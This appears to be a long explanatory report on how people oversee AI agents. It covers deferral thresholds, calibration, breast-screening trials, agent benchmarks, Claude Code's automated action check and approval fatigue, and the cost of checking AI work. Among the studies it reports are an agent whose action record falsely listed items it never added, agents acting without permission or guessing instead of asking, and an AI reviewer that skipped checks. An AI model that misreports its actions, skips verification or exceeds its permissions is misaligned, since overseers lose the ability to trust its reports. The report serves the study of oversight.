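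"Learning to defer" trains a system to make this comparison. Mozannar and Sontag show that, if only accuracy matters, the best policy is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also allows for a fixed cost of consulting the expert. If *q* is the chance that the person gets the case wrong, and a mistake costs *L* whoever makes it, handing the case over is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *k*. A clerk who catches 80% of the agent's mistakes and adds none of her own has *q* = 0.2*p*. Then *p* − *q* = 0.8*p*, which gives the earlier rule.

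Mozannar and Sontag train such a system on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. They give the model an extra output, "defer", and train it to favour that output where the expert tends to be right. Because the model learns to answer and to defer at the same time, training can focus on the cases the expert handles less well.

An experiment tested the method on small photographs in ten classes, using labels from ordinary people to simulate an average annotator. The annotator was right about 95% of the time overall, but only 91% on cats. The trained system, counting both its own answers and the annotator's, reached 96.3% accuracy. A simpler method, which trains the model separately and then compares its confidence with an estimate of the annotator's, reached 95.1%. But the trained system handed the annotator about 48% of the pictures, compared with about 21%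 for the simpler method, and the experiment did not account for the annotator's time.

Deferring can also be unfair to some groups. In another experiment, a model working alone to detect hate speech and offensive language wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. When the researchers used the simpler method to share the work with a simulated expert who was almost even-handed, the gap grew to 45 points. A company therefore has to test the whole arrangement, because testing the model and the reviewers separately would not have revealed the wider gap.

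In an office, the biggest obstacle to learning to defer is probably the data. The wholesaler would need a record of what its clerks decided and whether they were right, and that record would become much less useful when a clerk left. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the method to experts who change over time.

### Calibration and confident errors

A threshold of 2.5% is useful only if the agent's estimates can be trusted. An agent is calibrated if the error rates it predicts match how often it is wrong. For example, if a calibrated agent gives 1,000 invoices a 2% chance of error, about 20 will be wrong. If 80 are wrong, the real risk is 8%, which is above the threshold, so all 1,000 should have gone to a clerk.

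A calibrated agent may still not help in choosing what to review. An agent that gave each of the 9,500 invoices a 1% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, since 95 of them are wrong, but the clerk couldn't tell from its estimates which invoices were more likely to be wrong.

Even with good estimates, some mistakes get through. In the example with the new suppliers, the other 8,500 invoices contain 45 mistakes, an error rate of about 0.5%. The cost rule correctly sends none of these invoices to a clerk, so all 45 mistakes go through. An agent that has misread a supplier's name may find that everything else matches and put the chance of error at 0.1%. To catch that invoice, the wholesaler would have to set its threshold so low that a clerk would review nearly everything. Fixed rules, random checks and people who happen to be watching can catch such errors because they don't depend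 on the agent's estimate.

Estimates can also get worse after a system goes into use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis prediction model whose calibration had decayed unnoticed in routine use. When outside researchers tested the model, its scores were only moderately better than chance at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

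### One reader or two

A Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI used a risk threshold to decide how many radiologists would read a mammogram. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and on the riskier examinations the software also marked suspicious areas.

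About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, which would cut the work by 45%. The measured reduction was 44.2%. Sánchez reports that radiologists also found more cancers with the AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 with standard screening.

Single readers could miss dangerous cancers even if screening found more cancers overall, so the trial's main test was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for 105,915 women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76. The AI group's rate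 was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed because the top of that interval was below the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, but the result doesn't establish that AI lowers the number of interval cancers.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, but they would still count toward the 80.5%. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

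The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the examinations from the benefit of the marks on the images. Much of the increase in detection may come from the marks, while the saving in work clearly comes from the sorting.

The saving depends on the threshold. An earlier study allowed a single reader only for scores of 1 to 7 and cut the workload by 32.6%, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*. Software can also add reviews. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high AI score sent an examination to a conference of radiologists even if neither human reader had seen anything wrong.

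In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, so one person could still find a cancer that the software had confidently scored 2. The trial provides good evidence for dropping the second reader from low-risk cases, but little evidence about dropping the only reader, as the wholesaler does when it pays 9,500 invoices without review.

### Agents that ask too little or too much

Unlike the screening software, which only had to score a finished image, an agent has to detect mid-task that it lacks a fact or permission. Several tests from 2026 suggest that agents are bad at this.

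In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, without being told how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answers only those about the missing or unclear information. Four leading models of the time solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

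The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks and mostly guessed the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of them, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, asking about 61% of them, with just over half of its questions relevant. The researchers also found agents that were fully confident in wrong beliefs and never noticed a gap. No uncertainty trigger can catch errors of this kind.

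The low scores exaggerate how seldom the agents ask, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent asks about each gap 61% of the time, independently, it will cover all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. All four models are also several generations old. The researchers trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, so developers can probably teach this skill.

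An agent may have all the facts it needs and still lack permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. That request reasonably covers moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but not deleting it permanently.

The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the three human judges would have held back. They held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the judges would have acted. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that acted most readily, with rates of 55% and 19%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted least readily, with rates of 20% and 29%. The judges, all computer-science students, agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the mismatches between the models and the majority are differences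 in judgment rather than errors.

Models also ask less often when they are doing the work than when they are judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of judgments, but in only 4.2% of the same scenarios when it had to carry out the task with software tools. The second version did not show the model the proposed action or mention permission in the instructions, which may explain part of the drop. Still, if a buyer tests an agent by asking "Would you check with me before doing this?", the answer may be much more cautious than the agent's later behaviour.

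Written rules worked far better. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy, they decided correctly whether to act or ask at least 97% of the time. With ordinary written policies, their few mistakes were asking when they didn't need to. This is a good reason for the wholesaler to write down its $25,000 limit instead of telling the agent to use its discretion with large payments. But the policies in the test were short and clear, and a rule can only cover situations that somebody thought of.

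### Who stops whom in Claude Code

In an early-2026 study of agent autonomy in real use, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can recognize, to some extent, when a task is hard, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

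Anthropic found that the agent's most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to get passwords or other access. Only 11% were to get approval before acting. In most cases, then, the agent needed the user to decide what they wanted or to supply something it lacked.

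Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In many of these cases, the agent probably should have asked. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, so their oversight depends more on noticing trouble themselves.

People seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among Anthropic's business customers and other developers who build on its models, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Claude classified these records and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

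Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. All this evidence comes from one company, and much of it from programming, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works. An accounts clerk who lets an agent run and waits for signs of trouble may not learn of an error until a supplier complains.

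Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automated check by default instead of asking users to approve single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of those requests, probably often out of habit, though they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude put to them. A separate model now examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval.

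Cursor, which makes a rival programming agent, has a similar check and reports that only about 7% of chats are interrupted even once. Such a check is less affected by the agent's overconfidence, because a separate model makes the decision. But in Anthropic's test, a check of this kind blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, so about one in nine would have run without anyone being asked.

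## How people check AI work and what checking costs

A person who receives an agent's result has to check whether it is right, and the time this takes reduces the time the agent saved. Checking can take seconds even when the work would have taken days. For example, a client who expected eight minutes of video and receives eight seconds knows at once that the result is wrong. Checking can also take longer than doing the job, such as when a programmer has to work out why an agent changed forty files to fix one bug.

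### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task would take a person *H* hours to do herself. Reviewing the agent's result takes her *r* hours, and the result is good enough with probability *p* (here the chance of success, not of a mistake). If it isn't good enough, she does the task from scratch. Delegating then costs her *r* hours every time and another *H* hours in a share 1 − *p* of cases. It saves time on average if

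*r* + (1 − *p*) × *H* < *H*, which simplifies to *r* < *p* × *H*.

On a six-hour task, she can spend up to three hours on the review if the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent succeeds 15.8% of the time, as Claude Fable 5 did on the Remote Labor Index, the limit is about 57 minutes. The time she spends writing instructions counts towards *r*, but the agent's working time doesn't, as long as she has something else to do.

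Delegation can still be worthwhile at a low success rate if bad results are easy to recognise. The Remote Labor Index judges took 11 minutes on average to evaluate projects that typically took a professional 11.5 hours. If checking were always that fast, an agent would save time even if it succeeded on only 1.6% of such projects. A real client would need longer because they wouldn't have a professional's finished work to compare with, as the judges did.

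Patwardhan and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate how much time AI could save on GDPval's office tasks. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, professionals reported needing 404 minutes on average, and graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a result for the first time. The break-even success rate is therefore 109/404, or about 27%. The researchers count a success only when the grader prefers the model's work to the professional's.

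| Model | Success rate | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its results 90 times as fast as the professionals, but reviewing them and redoing the failures used up nearly all of the time saved. In the last column, the expert asks for new attempts until one is good enough. The expert has to review each attempt, so this helps with a good model but wastes time with a poor one.

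These models are old, and by early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its comparisons. That rate would make the work about 1.9 times as fast if a review still took 109 minutes. Even a perfect model would make it only 3.7 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result.

### Repairs and missed errors

The GDPval estimate assumes that the expert throws away every AI result she doesn't prefer to a professional's. But when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing results, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Much of the rejected work was therefore usable, either as it stood or after repair. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) replaces the assumption with a range. GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times as fast if every failure needs a complete redo, and 3.56 times as fast if fixing failures takes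 no time.

If a repair takes *R* hours, delegation saves time when *r* < *H* − (1 − *p*) × *R*. If an agent succeeds at the six-hour task 15.8% of the time and each failure takes three hours to repair, delegation saves time when the review takes less than about three and a half hours.

A reviewer also misses some failures, and somebody deals with them later. Lijo's title comes from Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who shaved with two razors at once to save 44 seconds and gave it up after spending two minutes bandaging his throat. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the failures and each missed one costs *L* hours, the condition becomes

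*r* < *H* − (1 − *p*) × [*c* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × *L*].

The table gives the longest review that is worth doing for a six-hour task. In the last column, the reviewer catches 60% of failures and each missed failure wastes ten hours.

| Chance of success | Redo every failure | Repair in 3 hours | Repair in 3 hours, some failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 57 min | 3 h 28 min | 1 h 7 min |
| 50% | 3 h | 4 h 30 min | 3 h 6 min |
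| 90% | 5 h 24 min | 5 h 42 min | 5 h 25 min |

If a missed failure takes up 20 hours instead of ten, the 15.8% agent isn't worth using, however quick the review is. But people make mistakes too. If the person would have got the task wrong 5% of the time, at ten hours per mistake, every limit in the last column rises by half an hour.

Lijo compares the time AI saves with the time needed to correct its errors, using an experiment in which management consultants had to solve a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They spent 11.5 fewer minutes on the task itself, a saving of about 30%, but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. The AI therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes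 to correct.

### Redoing and reading

The most thorough check is to do the task again without looking at the agent's result and then compare the two. At the wholesaler, a clerk would enter an invoice from the original PDF and compare her figures with the agent's. This takes the full *H* hours, so it makes sense only when a mistake would be very expensive, or on a few cases to measure how often the agent is wrong. It also misses errors in the source. If the warehouse miscounted the tiles, the clerk and the agent will both enter the wrong number.

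Reading the whole result and comparing it with the sources takes less time than doing the task. In GDPval, it took 27% as long. But a reviewer may not notice what the agent left out. In the tax example, every sentence the agent wrote to Anna about selling her condo was correct, and a reviewer could have confirmed each one without noticing that the August 2027 deadline was missing.

Lijo uses a model from the theory of searching for hidden objects to work out how long a reviewer should read. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a fault, a fault takes ten minutes to repair, and a missed one leads to ten hours of lost time. The chance of finding the fault within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/5), so each extra minute of reading is less likely to find it than the one before. The reviewer should stop when another minute of reading is likely to save less than a minute of later work.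 That point comes after about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are faulty, and after less than one minute if 1% are. If fewer than 0.85% are faulty, the reviewer shouldn't read the drafts at all.

In both of the cases where she reads, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault. When the agent improves, she reads for less time, so the finished work is no more accurate until the agent is good enough to go unchecked. This result depends on the assumption about how people search, and Lijo finds that it no longer holds exactly under other assumptions. Unlike a better agent, faster checking reduces the number of faults that get through, for example when the agent links each figure to its place in the source and faults take half as long to find.

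### Sampling

With sampling, a clerk checks a random selection of the agent's results. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, the chance that 299 random invoices are all correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A clerk who checks 299 random invoices and finds no mistake can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q* takes 3/*q* results with no mistakes. At six minutes per invoice, the wholesaler would pay for about 30 hours of checking instead of 950 for all 9,500 invoices.

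The rule assumes that the clerk notices every mistake. If she catches only 80%, she needs about 373 clean invoices to support the same conclusion. The count should also start again when the wholesaler switches to a new model or takes on suppliers whose invoices look different.

Sampling measures how often the agent fails without finding most of the failures. If 95 of the 9,500 payments are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them, leaving about 92 uncorrected. That may be acceptable for small overpayments, but a sample will probably miss a fraudulent change of bank details that happens once a year.

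### Tests and code review

A test is a program that runs the agent's work and compares the result with the expected one. Somebody has to write it, but after that each run costs almost nothing. Simple tests can catch many errors. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 made for GDPval contained black squares where characters should have been. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its documents to images, inspect them before submitting, and do other formatting checks. The squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

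Tests catch only the problems their authors thought of, so programmers also review each other's pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The reviewer reads the changed lines and the explanation, and asks whether the change fits the project and who will maintain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that reviewers want AI-written changes to come with a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who will answer questions and look after the code later. They don't reject changes just because AI wrote them. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, so the sender saves time by giving the reviewer more work.

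Measurements of the extra work differ widely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that reviews of AI-written code take 11.8% more rounds of comments than reviews of human code (about 1.97 rounds on average, compared with 1.76), and part of the increase consists of the agents' own replies. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, based on two years of data from 22,000 developers who use the company's software, reports that median review time rose fivefold and 31% more pull requests went through with no review. Developers also finished 34% more tasks, and bugs per developer rose by 54%. The longer review time could mean closer reading or just a longer queue, and with more changes to review, the number that go unreviewed would grow somewhat even if reviewers were as careful as before.

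In public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it has become less common to accept agents' code without human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. But in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human changes. Whether independent review is more or less common for agents' code than for human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer, since the developer didn't write the code but did ask for it and wants it accepted.

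### METR's developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on AI and programming time, though it is now mostly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

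The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Without this time they would still have been roughly 8% slower, so it explains only part of the slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting, and they knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add.

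Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so this average doesn't show how often AI helped. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) found that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Coding agents have improved so much since then that neither trial is a good guide to programming in late 2026. Still, developers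 in the first trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so staff impressions are not a reliable way for a company to judge whether checking takes more time than the agent saves.

### Reading the agent's record of its steps

Many agents keep a record that describes each step they took and includes screenshots of the web pages they visited. A reviewer can look through it for the point where something went wrong, which should be quicker than redoing the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

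In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The tasks were to order a pizza, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for young visitors and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent's record of its actions can also be false. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items added to the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

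Participants found the records long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary for the second study, in which people judged finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Using the checklist took about 525 seconds per task instead of 390. Each summary came with its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number off a page.

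For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, with links from each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged some answers with the new display and some with the old, with about five minutes for each answer. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they found an error, it took them 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, although with so few people this difference could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

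The green check marks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so requirements got a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported meeting them. Participants tended to check the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshot, and to overlook other mistakes. They also had no good way to tell which websites the agent should have visited but didn't.

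The study was small and its questions were simple, so it is limited evidence about a company's staff, who know their own suppliers. The participants also didn't want the answers for themselves. In the first study, where participants had more say over the goal, some decided that five of six recipes was good enough, and others changed what they wanted once they saw the options. A better record wouldn't remove the need for a person in such cases, because only the user can tell when they are satisfied.

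### Using a second AI

A second AI can read everything, at any hour, for far less than a person costs. The Center for AI Safety built one to replace the human judges of the Remote Labor Index. The automated judge inspected the agent's work and the professional's in the programs they were made for, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The center adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of projects by four earlier AI systems, as the human judges had, and then used it to judge two newer models.

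| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on 43 of 240 projects, while the human judges accepted 15. At least 28 of the 43 were therefore projects the human judges had rejected. The automated judge's ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but it is too inaccurate for a client deciding whether to pay for a logo.

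The center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To assess a 3D model, the judge has to open it in the right program, turn it around and look at it from below, and agents are bad at operating such programs. A judge that can't do this sees only the pictures, such as GPT-5.5's attractive image of a bathroom, which hid a misshapen 3D model. This is probably also why the judge failed on the newer AI models in particular, since their work looks better at first sight and so more of the remaining faults are in places the judge doesn't inspect.

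Checking work is sometimes easier than doing it. Someone who can't compose music can still tell that a video is silent. On GDPval's documents and spreadsheets, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI still doesn't treat the grader as a full substitute for the experts.

A second AI can also repeat the first one's mistakes. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, by Murray, describes economic research by Christian Catalini and his co-authors, who call AI checking AI a "tempting shortcut" because two systems with the same assumptions can confirm each other's errors. Using a model from another developer may help, but two models that both struggle with 3D software can still miss the same error.

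An AI reviewer may skip checking another AI's work when told that errors are rare. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures from companies' quarterly reports, and planted a wrong figure in 30% of them. The reviewer could look up the original figures at a stated cost per lookup. When told the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

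Every time the AI reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the brief. A company can avoid much of this problem by requiring the AI reviewer to check every figure instead of letting it decide how much checking is worthwhile. That works for nine numbers that are easy to look up in a known source. But the automated judge of the Remote Labor Index examined the work and still accepted work that clients would have sent back.

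### Formal proof

Each step in a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check every step mechanically. In November 2026, people used Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, to check a piece of AI work that no one could have read.

On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean code. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need 590 days to read it. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent program took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check it on a large computer.

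The computer can confirm that the proof proves its final statement, but people have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only a few lines long. Under the hypothesis, wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, except at the inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the input 1, where the function is undefined. If its author had excluded other inputs by mistake, the computer would still have accepted a proof, but of an easier theorem.

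*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal version of the statement the year before Claude's proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people checked the proof over the following day. Dozens compiled the code. Others put the library's statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that the proof's conclusion was exactly that statement. People then ran several independently written checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

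Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, and Rubinstein (2026) used it to run a separate set in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Checking this way is much safer than asking a second AI for its opinion, because the result comes from programs that anyone can run again.

The check shows that the theorem is true but doesn't explain why in a way people can follow. Rubinstein is using three AI systems to help write an explanation of the proof for mathematicians. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove, though the Lean version does. Mathematicians need such an explanation if they want to use the ideas elsewhere, though a company that only needs a correct result does not.

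The same method works for some software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, that an AI translated into the Lean language and proved correct. The theorem states that any data under one gigabyte can be compressed at any compression level and then decompressed to give back the original. Testing could check only some of those inputs. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Somebody still has to check whether the theorem omits anything the program needs to do.

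Most office work has no statement of this kind to prove. The wholesaler could specify that every payment above $25,000 needs a recorded approval, and have an AI prove that the payment software follows this rule. But a proof couldn't show that 40 pallets of tiles arrived, or that the finance manager read the invoice before approving it.

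## How often human reviewers catch mistakes

The value of a review depends on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 2% of 10,000 invoices wrong, and a clerk checks them all at six minutes each. If the clerk catches 80% of the 200 mistakes, 40 get through. If the clerk catches 50%, 100 get through, and the checking still takes 1,000 hours. In recent experiments, reviewers mostly caught between a quarter and three-quarters of an AI's mistakes, but in the largest one they caught fewer than one in seven.

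### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation and is about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

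Operators also need time to learn what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Citing Mackworth's 1950 research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

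Slow reactions matter less for an accounts clerk than for a plant operator, because she has time to look up the purchase order before she decides on an invoice. But she also gets the cases that the agent couldn't settle, and when she checks the payments that went through, she is looking for a few faults in a long series of correct results.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an AI product that was wrong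 so often would probably not stay in use for long.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

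The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 20. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than this average. Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial did not test whether the physicians would have done better without it.

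Reviewers also miss mistakes when checking is their only task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed omissions about as often as false statements.

### Habit and long sessions

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic measured how well people review these requests before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

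Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers knew they were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so some may have approved a command they would have refused on their own computers. People who click through requests quickly also reach the fiftieth one sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Still, one would expect a decline if vigilance fades over a long session.

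The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that it let through. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the check also blocked most of the commands that the testers refused.

Some users turn off permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of them among the same 80, the request didn't make clear what the agent would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. People report agents when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't show how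 often users give up reviewing. But Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests off.

### Rare mistakes

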